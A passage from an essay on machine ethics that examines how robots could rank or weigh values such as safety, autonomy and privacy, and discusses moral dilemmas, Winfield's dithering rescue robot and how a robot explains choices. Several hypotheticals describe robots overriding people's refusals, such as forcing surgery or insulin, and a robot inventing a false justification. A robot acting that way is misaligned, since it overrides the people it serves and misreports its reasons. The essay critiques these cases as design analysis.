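Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues apply their result to a simulated car on a small grid. The car should reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumpy areas. Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort ranks above achievement, which means reaching the destination quickly. The car loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy area. It gains 14 achievement points when it arrives and loses 1 for each earlier step.

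The method first computes every plan that is best under some set of positive weights, which gives 14 plans. It then picks the plan that the dictionary order ranks highest and calculates the smallest weights that make that plan the best of the 14.

| Plan | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement alone | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Dictionary order | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting weights are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. With these weights, a simple learning program found the plan that hits nobody and avoids every bump.

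Safety is the most important value but has the smallest weight. This does no harm on this map, because the car can arrive without hitting anyone or driving over a bump. But the weighted penalty is 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian, 7.5 for driving over a bump and 1 for each step. On a map where the car could avoid a bump or save six steps only by hitting a pedestrian, it would hit the pedestrian. The proof covers only the environment for which the weights were calculated, so engineers have to recalculate them whenever the environment changes.

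The calculation slows down quickly as the number of values grows. On artificial test grids with seven positions in each direction, it took about 6 seconds for four values, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Almost all of this time goes into finding the plans that are best under some weights. A designer could re-rank the same values in well under a second, because that step doesn't have to be repeated.

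The method uses weights to imitate a dictionary order, so it has the same problems as strict priority. It requires a total order, so Autonomy and Privacy would have to be ranked against each other. It also compares plans by their expected scores, so even tiny risks count. If one plan had a one-in-ten-billion chance of hitting someone and another had none, the dictionary order would choose the second, however long the detour.

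### Choosing exchange rates

Weights are more useful when designers choose them to express trade-offs they accept. Each pair of weights implies an exchange rate, such as how much risk a walk is worth, and the resident's choices can help designers set it. Suppose she would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for a walk to the shop, but not a one-in-100,000 risk. If the walk counts as 1 point, her death should count as a loss of between 100,000 and a million points.

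Under these weights, a risk of one in ten billion is negligible for most purposes, because it subtracts at most 0.0001 points. The weights still protect the resident from large risks. Ten years of daily walks are worth about 3,650 points. Even if a death counts as only 100,000 points, those walks can make up for a risk of at most 3.65%, so they would not justify a risk of 5%. The weighted sum lets her accept small risks for the sake of her freedom but behaves like strict priority when the risk is large, because the number of walks she can take is limited.

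A single exchange rate may still be more precise than anyone can justify. Designers can instead use a range of rates and rank one option above another only if it has the higher total at every rate in the range. This gives a partial order, as does keeping only the rankings that several people share.

Suppose the designers think an unobserved afternoon is worth between half a walk and two walks. The tracked walk and the unobserved afternoon then remain unranked. But suppose choosing a radio station by voice is worth a hundredth of a walk, and the video it requires takes away as much privacy as ten unobserved afternoons provide. That loss is worth between 5 and 20 walks, so the robot keeps the cameras off at every rate in the designers' range. The bitstrings could not represent this difference between the two choices.

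The three ways of washing show how much depends on the method:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict priority for risk | Sink, then shower, then bath |
| Ignore differences in risk below 1 | A cycle |
| Bands of width 1, or a limit of 1 | Shower, then sink, then bath |
| One unit of risk costs 1 comfort point | Bath, then shower, then sink |
| One unit of risk costs 2 comfort points | Sink, then shower, then bath |
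| Any cost from 1 to 2 comfort points | All three unranked |

A range of rates doesn't solve the doctor's problem, because as long as the highest rate is finite, enough chocolates outweigh a life at every rate in the range. Designers who reject that result can cap the total value of small pleasures below the value of a life. But close to the cap, another thousand chocolates would add almost nothing, even when no life is at stake.

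## Which moral dilemmas does a value order settle, and which does it not?

Designers can rank values strictly or weigh them against each other, but some conflicts seem to leave a robot with no acceptable option under either method. Philosophers call these moral dilemmas, though they disagree about which cases qualify and whether any do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the usual conditions for a dilemma. A person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The last condition excludes many conflicts, including one that Socrates describes in Plato's *Republic*. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend, who has since lost his mind and wants it back. Returning it would repay a debt, but preventing harm clearly matters more, so the man should keep it for now.

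Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, counts a case as a genuine dilemma only if the person does something wrong whatever she does, and deserves blame or guilt for it. This excludes several kinds of hard choice:

- She doesn't know which option is right.
- The decision is agonising, but one option is permissible.
- She breaks an obligation for a good reason and owes someone an apology.
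- She can't help everyone who is equally in need, and nobody has a special claim on her help.

Work on robots sometimes uses "dilemma" more loosely. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, define an ethical dilemma as a situation in which no decision is possible without overriding a principle. By that definition, the borrowed weapon is a dilemma too. The loose definition is useful to designers because it covers every case where a ranking could matter, but they can't use it to tell whether the robot has a right option.

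A partial order only compares options with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them is morally acceptable. A robot choosing from a finite list always has a maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats, even if everything on the list is wrong. Designers can still sort cases by the result of the robot's comparison.

| Result | Example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Speeding to a hospital, healing on the Sabbath | One value outranks the other |
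| Not settled | Saving one of two twins | The same value favours both options |
| Not settled | Reporting a father's crime | The two values are unranked |
| Settled wrongly | Operating on someone who refuses | The ranking suits other cases but not this one |
| Settled only in name | Helping one's "neighbour" | People agree on the ranking but not on what the word covers |

### Conflicts that a ranking settles

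Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit to get a relative to hospital. If the digits stand for Life and Lawfulness, speeding is written 10 and keeping to the limit is written 01. Life outranks Lawfulness, so speeding ranks higher.

*Writing a Moral Code* adds that the driver might kill someone on the way. Life then counts on both sides, so ranking it above Lawfulness no longer settles the dilemma. The driver has to compare the relative's need for quick treatment with the danger to everyone else on the road. Speed limits exist largely to protect lives, so a robot that treated them only as law would overlook the main reason to obey them.

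McGrath and Gupta also discuss healing on the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids work. In Mark's Gospel, Jesus defends it by ranking saving life above the duty to rest. Elsewhere he points out that his listeners would pull a sheep out of a pit on the Sabbath, and that a human being is worth more than a sheep. This argument assumes that rankings carry over, so that if a human's welfare outranks a sheep's, and a sheep's welfare outranks Sabbath rest, then a human's welfare outranks Sabbath rest. The Dead Sea Scrolls record the view of a group who would have left the sheep in the pit. They did not rank a sheep's welfare above Sabbath rest, so this argument gave them no reason to accept its conclusion.

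A ranking is needed only if no option respects both values. The man in Mark's story has a withered hand, and a critic could say that he could have waited until the next day to be healed. Unless the delay would harm him, waiting respects both values and is better than the alternatives however the values are ranked.

The philosopher Dan Hicks thinks many apparent dilemmas come from considering too few options. In *Virtue Ethics for Robots* (2014), he describes a military robot facing enemy soldiers who have barricaded themselves in a building with a dozen children. If the robot attacks, it may kill the children, and if it holds back, the soldiers may escape. It could also drive everyone out with smoke or call for support. The order can't generate these options, because it only ranks the ones it receives. Hicks worried that robots would be too rigid to think of them. This is less of a concern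 now that AI models can propose several reasonable actions for a household scene, as they did for Han and colleagues, though someone still has to check that the proposals would work.

### Two lives, one value

In McGrath and Gupta's example, a parent has no basis for putting one twin's life before the other's. If both twins are trapped in a fire and the parent can reach only one, ranking Life above every other value doesn't settle the choice, because Life is a reason for both rescues. Life would have to outrank itself, which the definition of a partial order forbids. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral rule can't override itself either.

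The result depends slightly on how designers write the strings. If one digit records whether the parent saves a life, both rescues get a 1 and tie. If each twin has a separate digit, the rescues get 10 and 01, and neither ranks above the other.

Even when the order does not settle a dilemma, it can rule out some options. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. If each child is represented by a digit, 1 for living and 0 for dying, her options are 10, 01 and 00. Refusing (00) is worse than either alternative, so the order rules it out and leaves two maximal options, saving one child or saving the other.

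Philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist give a similar answer. They think Sophie has a single obligation, to save one child or the other, rather than two conflicting ones. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Nair credits this reply to Alan Donagan. It works well when a passer-by can save only one of two drowning strangers, because few people think the passer-by does wrong, whichever stranger she saves.

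The reply is less convincing for Sophie. She has to take part in choosing a child to die, and some philosophers think that every option open to her is forbidden. The twins' parent also differs from the passer-by, because each child has a special claim on a parent's help. But the strings 10, 01 and 00 could describe the strangers, the twins or Sophie's children, so the order gives the same maximal options in all three cases, whether or not choosing one of those options would be wrong.

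### Loyalty against justice

Confucius and a governor disagreed about whether a son should report his father for stealing a sheep. The governor ranked justice above loyalty and Confucius ranked loyalty above justice, so either ranking settles the dilemma. Someone who accepts only the rankings they share can't settle it that way, because those rankings don't place justice above loyalty or loyalty above justice.

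McGrath and Gupta see the same conflict in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father. They read Socrates, like Confucius, as putting the parent first, though they say the dialogue ends in an unresolved paradox about whether piety depends on the gods' approval. They suggest that a hierarchy of duties, perhaps matching a hierarchy of gods, might have resolved it. That would help if two gods disagreed about the prosecution, since the higher god's view could prevail. But it wouldn't explain whether an act is pious because the gods approve of it or they approve of it because it is pious, a question that would arise even if there were only one god.

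The stakes in the two stories also differ. The father in the *Analects* stole a sheep, while Euthyphro accuses his father of murder. Many people would keep quiet about the sheep but report the killing, and no fixed ranking of Loyalty and Justice gives both answers. Designers could get both by splitting Justice into two values, one for serious crimes, ranked above Loyalty, and one for petty crimes, ranked below it. The governor would still object to ranking Loyalty above Justice for petty crimes.

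The governor and Confucius may also have disagreed about what "uprightness" means. Huang Yong, a scholar whom McGrath and Gupta quote, writes that the governor understood it as treating everyone alike, while Confucius understood it as a son's genuine love for his father. If so, both might put uprightness first and still differ about what it requires.

The same person can hold both rankings. McGrath and Gupta compare the ancient cases to a driverless car that must either protect its passengers or save as many people as possible. They cite a 2016 study whose participants judged the car that saves the most lives to be the most moral, but preferred a car that would protect them. A survey of the same people might therefore produce opposite rankings, depending on whether the question was about what cars should do or which car they would like to own.

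### When either ranking gives a wrong answer

A robot that ranks preventing harm above consent could seize a passer-by who has cancer and operate on him despite his protests. If it ranks consent above preventing harm, someone carrying a bomb or a dangerous infection could order it to leave him alone. McGrath and Gupta use these cases to show that putting Asimov's laws in the right order is not enough.

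Suppose the digits stand for Preventing harm and Consent.

| Situation | Intervene | Leave him alone | What most people would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| He refuses cancer surgery | 10 | 01 | Leave him alone |
| He refuses to give up a bomb | 10 | 01 | Intervene |

The strings are the same in both rows, so any rule that compares only strings gives the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for one of the rows, whichever value ranks higher. If the designers leave the values unranked, the robot gets no answer for either row, though most people find both questions easy.

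The trouble is that Preventing harm covers both harm to other people and harm to the person refusing. Designers could separate them and rank harm to others first, consent second and harm to oneself last. With the digits in that order, operating on the cancer patient is 101 and leaving him alone is 110, so the robot leaves him alone. Stopping the bomber is 101 and obeying him is 010, so the robot stops him. (This is close to John Stuart Mill's view that only preventing harm to others can justify forcing an adult to do something.)

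Even this ranking can go wrong. A man with a mild cold might infect someone, and under strict priority the robot could lock him in his room. Another patient might refuse surgery only because he is delirious. The designers also need to decide how much harm counts and when a refusal is valid.

### Priorities that change with the situation

Another solution is to reverse the ranking when circumstances change. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) apply this to a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. Preventing harm comes first if the medicine is critical to her health, such as insulin for diabetes, but her autonomy comes first if it is something like a vitamin tablet.

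They write the priorities as rules with exceptions, in the form "when A, then B, unless C".

| Medicine | Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High or medium urgency | Gives it and calls for support within one minute |
| Critical | Low urgency | Gives it and calls for support within two hours |
| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals | Holds back and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals | Calls for support and restarts the count |

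These entries follow the coded rules. The plain-English version of the second rule also covers moderately urgent medicine, and it requires the robot to stand back for two hours *before* giving the medicine. If she needs it within two hours, the difference is serious, and a doctor who approved the English wording would not have approved what the robot does.

The reversal gives the right result for the vitamin tablet, because nobody should force a person to take one. But the rules also have the robot give insulin to a patient who refuses it, which is a milder version of the forced surgery. Many legal systems let adults refuse even life-saving treatment if they understand the consequences. Whether the patient understands them seems at least as important as whether the medicine is critical, yet the rules don't mention it. Townsend and colleagues do say that real cases might require assessing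 the user's emotional or cognitive state.

Changing the order with the context therefore shifts much of the judgement to deciding which facts reverse the ranking and which medicines count as critical. Townsend and colleagues want doctors, carers and patients to make these decisions, but have not yet collected their views. They also accept that their method can't guarantee that people will think of every exception.

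The robot in the example could also call for support without giving the medicine. GenEth's reminder robot had a similar choice between notifying an overseer and doing nothing. Calling a nurse intrudes on the patient's autonomy much less than giving her an injection she has refused, and it lets the nurse find out why.

### Agreed rankings, disputed words

People can agree on a ranking of values and still disagree about which action it requires. Jesus ranks love of God first and love of one's neighbour second. In his parable of the Good Samaritan, robbers leave a man lying by the road, and a priest walks past him. McGrath and Gupta point out that the priest could claim to be following the ranking. The man looks dead, and Leviticus forbids priests to touch a corpse unless it is a close relative's.

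The first digit stands for love of God and the second for love of neighbour. If keeping the purity law is part of loving God, walking past is 10 and stopping is 01, so the priest should walk past. If it isn't, walking past is still 10 but stopping is 11, so he should stop, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

The meaning of "neighbour" is just as open to dispute. The victim can't speak, and the robbers have taken the clothes that might have shown where he came from, so a passer-by can't tell whether he belongs to their own community. This matters only if "neighbour" means a member of one's own community rather than anyone at all.

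A manufacturer could exploit the same weakness by publishing Asimov's laws in their original order, defining "human" to exclude enemy soldiers, and building a weapon that obeys them. Anyone who inspects a robot's priorities should therefore ask to see the definitions as well as the ranking.

### Is a choice between equals a moral matter?

McGrath and Gupta suggest that a choice between equal alternatives might fall outside morality. This is more plausible for the twins than for Autonomy and Privacy. Neither twin's life counts for more, so which twin to save may well not be a moral question. But the parent still has a duty to save one of them.

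How the choice is made can also be right or wrong. Suppose a rescue robot can save only one of two strangers, and it picks the one whose family paid its manufacturer. Saving her would have been fine if the robot had picked her fairly, for example by tossing a coin, but now the other stranger's family has a legitimate complaint. The order doesn't capture this complaint, because the two rescues have the same strings whatever the robot's reason for choosing.

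Software can be unfair by accident, because many programs break ties by taking the first option in a list. If the list is alphabetical, the robot will save Aaron before Zoe every time. One such rescue looks arbitrary, but thousands amount to a policy of favouring some people over others with an equal claim.

McGrath and Gupta's own view of driverless cars counts against their suggestion. If programming a car to ignore who the pedestrians are amounts to a moral judgement that all lives are equal, then acting on that judgement is also a moral matter, and a method that favours some lives over others contradicts that judgement.

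### What does the losing side still have a claim to?

Suppose a robot in a care home has promised Ada a walk at three o'clock and promised Ben the same. The promises are equally important, and the robot can keep only one. If it goes with Ada, Ben still seems to have a claim to an explanation and perhaps a walk at four.

Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that an obligation can remain even when a moral conflict prevents someone from meeting it. In *Ethical consistency*, first published in 1965, Williams compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and desire. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true has a reason to give one up, but someone who can't satisfy two desires often still has the one she left unsatisfied. Williams thinks an obligation can survive a conflict as a desire does. Marcus takes a similar view of equal claims. According to Greenspan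 (1983), she holds that a doctor with two equally needy patients ought to save each of them, even though he can't save both.

Their opponents reply that this leads to a contradiction:

1. The robot ought to walk with Ada at three.
2. It ought to walk with Ben at three.
3. It can't do both.
4. If it ought to do each of two things, it ought to do both.
5. If it ought to do something, it can do it.

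The first, second and fourth statements imply that the robot ought to do both. The fifth then implies that it can, which contradicts the third.

Williams rejects the fourth statement, known as the agglomeration principle. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's account of moral conflict but thinks that rejecting the principle altogether goes too far. Nair gives an example of why people need it. If Smith ought to fight in the army or do public service, and he ought not to fight, it seems to follow that he ought to do public service. That conclusion depends on combining the two obligations. Beirlaen would allow obligations to be combined only when the person can carry them out together, which permits the conclusion about Smith but not the one about the robot.

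If a robot works out its duties by logic and its software combines duties that can't be carried out together, standard rules of inference let it derive a duty to do anything at all. The priority rule avoids this because it doesn't turn each value into a separate command. It gives the robot a list of maximal options, and the robot needs to take only one.

The best-known argument for genuine dilemmas appeals to guilt. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and leaving to fight with the Free French. The student would reasonably feel guilty either way. If guilt is reasonable only when a person has done something wrong, he does wrong whichever he chooses.

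Terrance McConnell objects that the student's reaction might be regret, which doesn't require wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic regrets the pain but has done nothing wrong. We can know that the student should feel guilt and not just regret only if we already know that he did wrong, which is what the argument is meant to prove. Nair replies that this objection works only if a belief about wrongdoing is all that distinguishes guilt from regret.

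McConnell's objection seems to stop the argument from proving that dilemmas exist, but Ben's claim doesn't depend on that proof. Even Sayre-McCord, who argues against genuine dilemmas, accepts that people can owe an apology for disappointing a legitimate expectation when they did the right thing. This may also help with an objection from Fives (2024), who thinks Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Ben was still counting on the walk, even if the defeated reason no longer bears on what the robot should do.

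A robot could use its bitstrings to track such claims. After it acts, it can list every value on which its chosen option has a 0 and an available alternative had a 1. On the icy morning, it keeps the resident indoors with the cameras on (1001) when the alternatives were 0101 and 0011, so the list contains Autonomy and Privacy. The robot could tell her that it is watching and why, turn the cameras off when she stops feeling dizzy, and offer her the walk when the ice has melted. For the twins, a single Life digit would produce an empty list, even though one child was left behind. Designers should therefore give each person who has a claim a separate digit.

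A list would not satisfy Hicks, who thinks that regret is part of responding properly to a dilemma and that robots disturb people because they lack it. A robot that apologised without feeling anything might disturb people even more. But most of what the losing side can claim, such as an explanation, compensation or a second chance, doesn't depend on the robot's feelings, and the people who programmed and deployed it can feel regret.

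They can also prevent some of these conflicts. Marcus points out that a set of rules is consistent if there is a possible world in which people can always obey all of them. The robot's promises to Ada and Ben are consistent in a similar sense, since it could have kept both if they had been for different times. A calendar that blocked the second booking would have prevented the conflict.

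## What should a robot do when the order does not pick an action?

On a dry day, the care robot's order leaves two maximal options, the tracked walk (1101) and the unobserved afternoon indoors (1011), and the resident can have only one of them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks that anyone in this position can act reasonably without a complete ranking. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes maximal options from optimal ones, which are at least as good as every other option, and argues that finding a maximal option is all that reasoning has to achieve.

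Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf thinks as hard as he can and still can't rank the two. In Sen's view, Ashraf can sensibly stop either attack, but he can't sensibly choose an option worse than both. Many people would put the thousand lives first, but Sen's argument only requires that some pairs can't be ranked. He accepts that a complete ranking would make decisions easier, but says this is no evidence that one exists.

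Sen also retells the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't work out which is better. One stack was probably better, so the donkey's ranking had a gap that more information could have filled. Sen calls such a gap tentative, and he calls a gap assertive if it remains after all possible reasoning. Either kind can remain when it is time to act. Eating from either stack was better than starving, so the donkey didn't need to fill the gap. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) makes the same point in its abstract about choices that people must make before they have finished judging.

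Sen accepts that reasoning alone can't tell Ashraf which maximal option to take. But there can still be good reasons to prefer one method of choosing over another, and a robot's designers have to pick a method.

### Discard, then choose

The robot can work in two steps:

1. Compare every pair of available options and discard each option that another one beats.
2. Choose one of the options that are left, by a method its designers have picked.

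The first step takes very little time. Thirty options make 435 pairs, and with ten values the priority rule needs at most 25 checks per pair, so the robot makes fewer than 11,000 simple checks. Moving from option to option until none is better could take fewer checks, but the robot wouldn't find out whether there are other maximal options. The result could also depend on where the robot started, which would be a method of choosing that the designers never picked.

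Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, designs robots that work in a similar way. He explains in *Ethical robots*, on the website Robohub, that the robot simulates its possible next actions and blocks the unsafe ones, and its ordinary controller then picks from the rest. He calls the simulator a consequence engine. Another Robohub article stresses that this engine only rules out actions.

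The second step matters because blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that the robot completes its task. Suppose a robot crossing a room reaches a hole, and both turning left and standing still are safe. If the controller always chose to stand still, the robot would avoid the hole but never get across the room.

Doing nothing is also an option and has its own string. If the care robot can't choose between the walk and the unobserved afternoon, and meanwhile leaves the door locked and the cameras on, the result is 1001, which ranks below both of those options.

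### A robot that dithered

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) showed that hesitation can do harm. They used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a "virtual hole" 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the hole's location, and every half second it simulated about 30 possible actions ten seconds ahead. A second robot, H, stood in for a person and couldn't detect the hole. When the simulation showed H heading for the hole, A drove into H's path, and H's own collision avoidance turned it away. With one H robot, A kept it out of the hole every time.

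The team then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's account on Robohub, gives the results of 33 runs:

| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

Winfield writes that A clearly had time to save one robot, but it "sometimes dithers", starting towards one and then turning to the other until it is too late to save either. A kept no record of its last decision, so it chose again every half second. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so A sometimes detected the danger to one first and got a head start.

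Robot A used numerical scores, so this wasn't a test of a partial order. The team also tested only one arrangement, which they had deliberately balanced, so the 42% doesn't measure how often a robot would fail in ordinary life. Even so, a robot that uses a partial order could easily fail in the same way. If each stand-in has one digit, with 1 meaning safe, then saving one is 10 or 01 and saving neither is 00. A robot that discards any option worse than another would never choose 00, but it can end up there by switching between 10 and 01.

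Choosing afresh also helps because A's simulation assumes that H moves in a straight line, which isn't quite true, and frequent updates correct the error. But the robot can update its predictions and still keep its target until another option ranks above pursuing it. Once H is safe or beyond help, going after H2 ranks above continuing to pursue H.

Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule to choose between H and H2, but left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is reasonable in an experiment where nobody can get hurt, but a robot in use needs some rule, because leaving one out also affects the people in danger.

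### Five ways to choose

Designers could have the robot choose at random, fall back on a safe default, apply a further criterion, follow a linear extension that they fix in advance, or ask a person. The table applies each method to the resident's afternoon and to a rescue like Winfield's, with people in place of the H robots.

| Method | Tracked walk or unobserved afternoon | Two people heading for a hole | Time to decide |
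|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Either | Either | Almost none |
| Safe default | Staying in, if that is the default | Standing still loses both | Almost none |
| Further criterion | For example, whichever she didn't do yesterday | For example, the nearer person | However long the measurement takes |
| Fixed linear extension | The walk every time, if Autonomy comes first | No help, because Life favours both | Almost none |
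| Asking a person | Whatever the resident says | Usually too slow | Seconds to hours |

A lottery is fair to people with equal claims, such as two strangers or a parent's twins. But a robot that chooses by lottery also ignores everything the numbers leave out, so it might keep the resident indoors on an afternoon when a friend is waiting for her at the shop.

How the robot draws also matters. Suppose its options are the tracked walk and three ways of spending an unobserved afternoon: with music, with the newspaper or in silence. An even draw among the four keeps her in three times out of four. To avoid this, the robot should first draw between the strings 1101 and 1011. It should also draw only once. A robot that tossed a new coin every half second would stay on one target for four tosses, or two seconds, only one time in eight.

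A safe default is most useful when other things have failed. It needs no working sensors or network connection, and people can learn to expect it. But the default may favour one value without anyone having defended that choice. If the care robot keeps the door locked whenever it is unsure, it puts Privacy above Autonomy every time. The default can even be an option that the first step would discard, such as keeping her in with the cameras on.

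Some ethical robots have a default built into their scoring. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a humanoid robot that helps a second one, again standing in for a person, to find the correct one of two buttons. About once a second, the robot scores five possible actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It enforces the best one only if the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2, and otherwise keeps its current behaviour. The difference indicates whether the decision matters much, but not whether the top two scores are close. If rescuing one person scored 0.90, rescuing another scored 0.91 and doing nothing scored 0, the robot would enforce the second rescue, and a tiny error in the next second's scores could send it to the first person instead.

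With a further criterion, the robot can respond to facts that the order ignores, such as distance, effort or whose turn it is. Taking turns works well for the resident, who would go out one day and have her privacy the next. But designers may introduce a ranking that nobody has approved this way. If the robot always chose between freedom and privacy by picking the option that used less electricity, most residents would find that insulting.

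The criterion can also produce ties. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built a logical model of Winfield's robot and verified that it acts to protect humans from harm whenever it can. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the model compares outcomes by how severe they are and by whether a human or a robot suffers them. If two people are heading for the same hole, the outcomes tie on both counts. Dennis and colleagues also admit that their method can't express some sensible exceptions, such as letting a robot come "too close" to a person to escape its own destruction.

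With a linear extension, the robot makes the same choice whenever it faces the same situation, and inspectors can check the extension before anyone switches the robot on. But it requires a ranking of Autonomy and Privacy that the care robot's designers couldn't defend. It also doesn't help in the rescue unless each person has a separate digit, and then the designers would have decided in advance whose life comes first.

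Designers can combine a lottery with an extension. Each morning the robot draws one of the diamond's two linear extensions at random and follows it all day, which keeps its choices consistent until the next draw. Autonomy and Privacy each have an equal chance of ranking above the other, no matter how many of the options involve staying in. As with rulebooks, this method never selects a beaten option, though it can exclude reasonable compromises.

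### Asking a person

The best reason to ask the resident is that her own freedom and privacy are at stake. In his 1997 article, Sen points out that people's preferences may depend on who does the choosing. She might be happy behind a locked door if she asked for it, but furious if the robot locked it unasked. In Chang's view, people can commit themselves to one of two options that are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren say robots can't do this, which is another reason to ask her.

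Asking fails when nobody can answer in time. In one of Winfield's runs, robot A had less than five seconds between detecting the danger and losing its chance to save either robot. Asking also fails if the robot does it so often that the resident says yes to everything. A robot that asks only about pairs its order can't rank has fewer questions, and it can ask her many of them in advance.

In a 2011 chapter on divine-command ethics for robots, Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor proposed a more extreme form of deferral. According to *Writing a Moral Code*, certain fixed commands override the robot's usual principles. Designers could add more tiers of commands, for example from society or the family, and draw them in a Hasse diagram. If two commands conflict and neither has priority, the robot waits for a "divine" agent to clarify.

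This spares the robot from improvising, but McGrath and Gupta doubt that it removes the moral problem. A supposedly divine command reaches the robot through a person, who may be wrong or wicked. They compare handing responsibility to the system with the Nazi soldiers' excuse that they were only following orders. The authority may also no longer exist, in which case a robot waiting for it to settle a conflict would wait forever. McGrath and Gupta mention the original *Battlestar Galactica*, in which robots keep fighting a war after their builders have died out.

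The robot should include waiting in its list of options, scored with digits like the others. On a dry afternoon, waiting a minute for the resident's answer barely inconveniences her. At the edge of the hole, waiting scores 00, so the robot should discard it.

### When one choice follows another

Sen's examples each involve a single decision, but a care robot makes one decision after another, and a series of choices that are each permissible can leave the resident worse off than she was at the start.

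Suppose the pavements are icy and the cameras have broken, so no option protects her life. She is indoors, unobserved, with the heating on (0011). The robot turns the heating off and takes her out with the tracker but without her warm coat (0100). Its order allows this because the two options are unranked. At the gate, the robot chooses again and brings her home, which the order allows for the same reason. But the boiler needs hours to warm the house, so she is now unobserved and cold (0010), which the robot's order ranks below her original situation (0011).

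If the warm house had still been available, the robot would have discarded the cold one. The first step compares only the options available at that moment, so it does not detect the loss. These designers have a consistent order, unlike the committee whose rankings formed a cycle, but their robot can still lose something by switching back and forth.

One remedy is for the robot to keep a list of options it has passed up and refuse any option that is worse than one on the list. A robot that had given up the warm morning would then refuse the cold one and carry on with the walk. As long as the robot can continue what it is doing, this rule always leaves it a permitted option, because it would not have chosen its current option if something on the list were better.

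The list can be short because the robot only has to store the best options it has passed up. In the care robot's order, any three strings include at least two that are ranked against each other, so the list needs at most two strings.

The list also helps with the cycles that some further criteria can cause. Suppose the robot settles unranked pairs by choosing whatever is quickest to arrange. Walking without the coat takes one minute, settling down in the cold house takes two, and walking with the coat takes three. The walk without the coat is quicker than the cold house, and the cold house is quicker than the walk with the coat, but the order ranks the walk with the coat above the walk without it. A robot that is offered these options two at a time could cycle through them indefinitely. With the list it stops after one round, because once it has passed up the walk with the coat, it refuses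 the walk without it.

Critics usually object that such a rule makes the robot's choice depend on something that no longer exists. The warm morning is gone, and the robot at the gate must choose between a cold walk and a cold house. A robot that had just arrived could take the resident home, but one that had been there all morning couldn't, even though the resident and the weather are the same. A defender can answer that neither option is better, so the robot gives up nothing of value by following the rule, and it avoids a loss it would have caused itself.

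This answer seems right as long as nothing else has changed. If the resident has twisted her ankle or no longer minds the cold, the digits are out of date, and the robot should revise its list before using it.

Sometimes the robot can't follow the rule. If the tracker's battery dies and the robot won't let her walk on untracked, the cold house may be the only option left, and the robot has to take her there regardless of which options it turned down earlier.

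Deciding how long the list should last is harder. Suppose that on Monday the robot passes up a comfortable tracked walk (1101) for a comfortable afternoon indoors (1011). On Tuesday it is raining and the heating has failed, so the robot must choose between a wet walk (1100) and a cold afternoon indoors (1010). The robot refuses the wet walk because it is worse than the walk it passed up on Monday, and she misses an outing on Tuesday too. The two days are separate, so Monday's choice should not affect Tuesday's. Designers should clear the list when one episode ends and another begins, but they have to decide where that happens, much as they have to choose the period for a risk budget.

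The rule also lets the robot's earlier choices strongly influence its later ones. After swapping the warm morning for the walk, it refuses the cold house as if Autonomy outranked Privacy. Some of the gap in the order remains, though, because the robot could still go back to a warm house if a neighbour offered one with the same privacy.

A robot that can plan far enough ahead may not need the list. If it compares whole plans before it starts, it will reject going out and coming back to a cold house, because staying in the warm house is better. Drawing one linear extension for the day also works. If the extension puts Autonomy first, the robot takes her out and doesn't turn back at the gate, and if it puts Privacy first, the robot never leaves the house. Planning ahead fails when the later options come as a surprise, and using one extension has the drawback of still putting one value first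 for the whole day.

### What the robot should report

In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), also on Robohub, Winfield concedes that his robot can't justify its decisions afterwards. He uses the philosopher James Moor's scale, on which a full ethical agent can make moral judgements and explain them. He thinks a machine would need something close to human intelligence to qualify. But a robot can give an accurate account of a choice without justifying it as a person would.

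When the robot explains a choice between unranked options, it should list the options and their digits, say which ones it discarded and what beat them, and name the method it used to pick from the rest. It shouldn't invent a ranking. If it chose the resident's walk by flipping a coin, it would be false to say "your freedom matters more than your privacy." The robot could tell her: "I could give you a walk or an afternoon without tracking, and I have no instruction that puts one first. I picked the walk at random. Would you rather stay in?"

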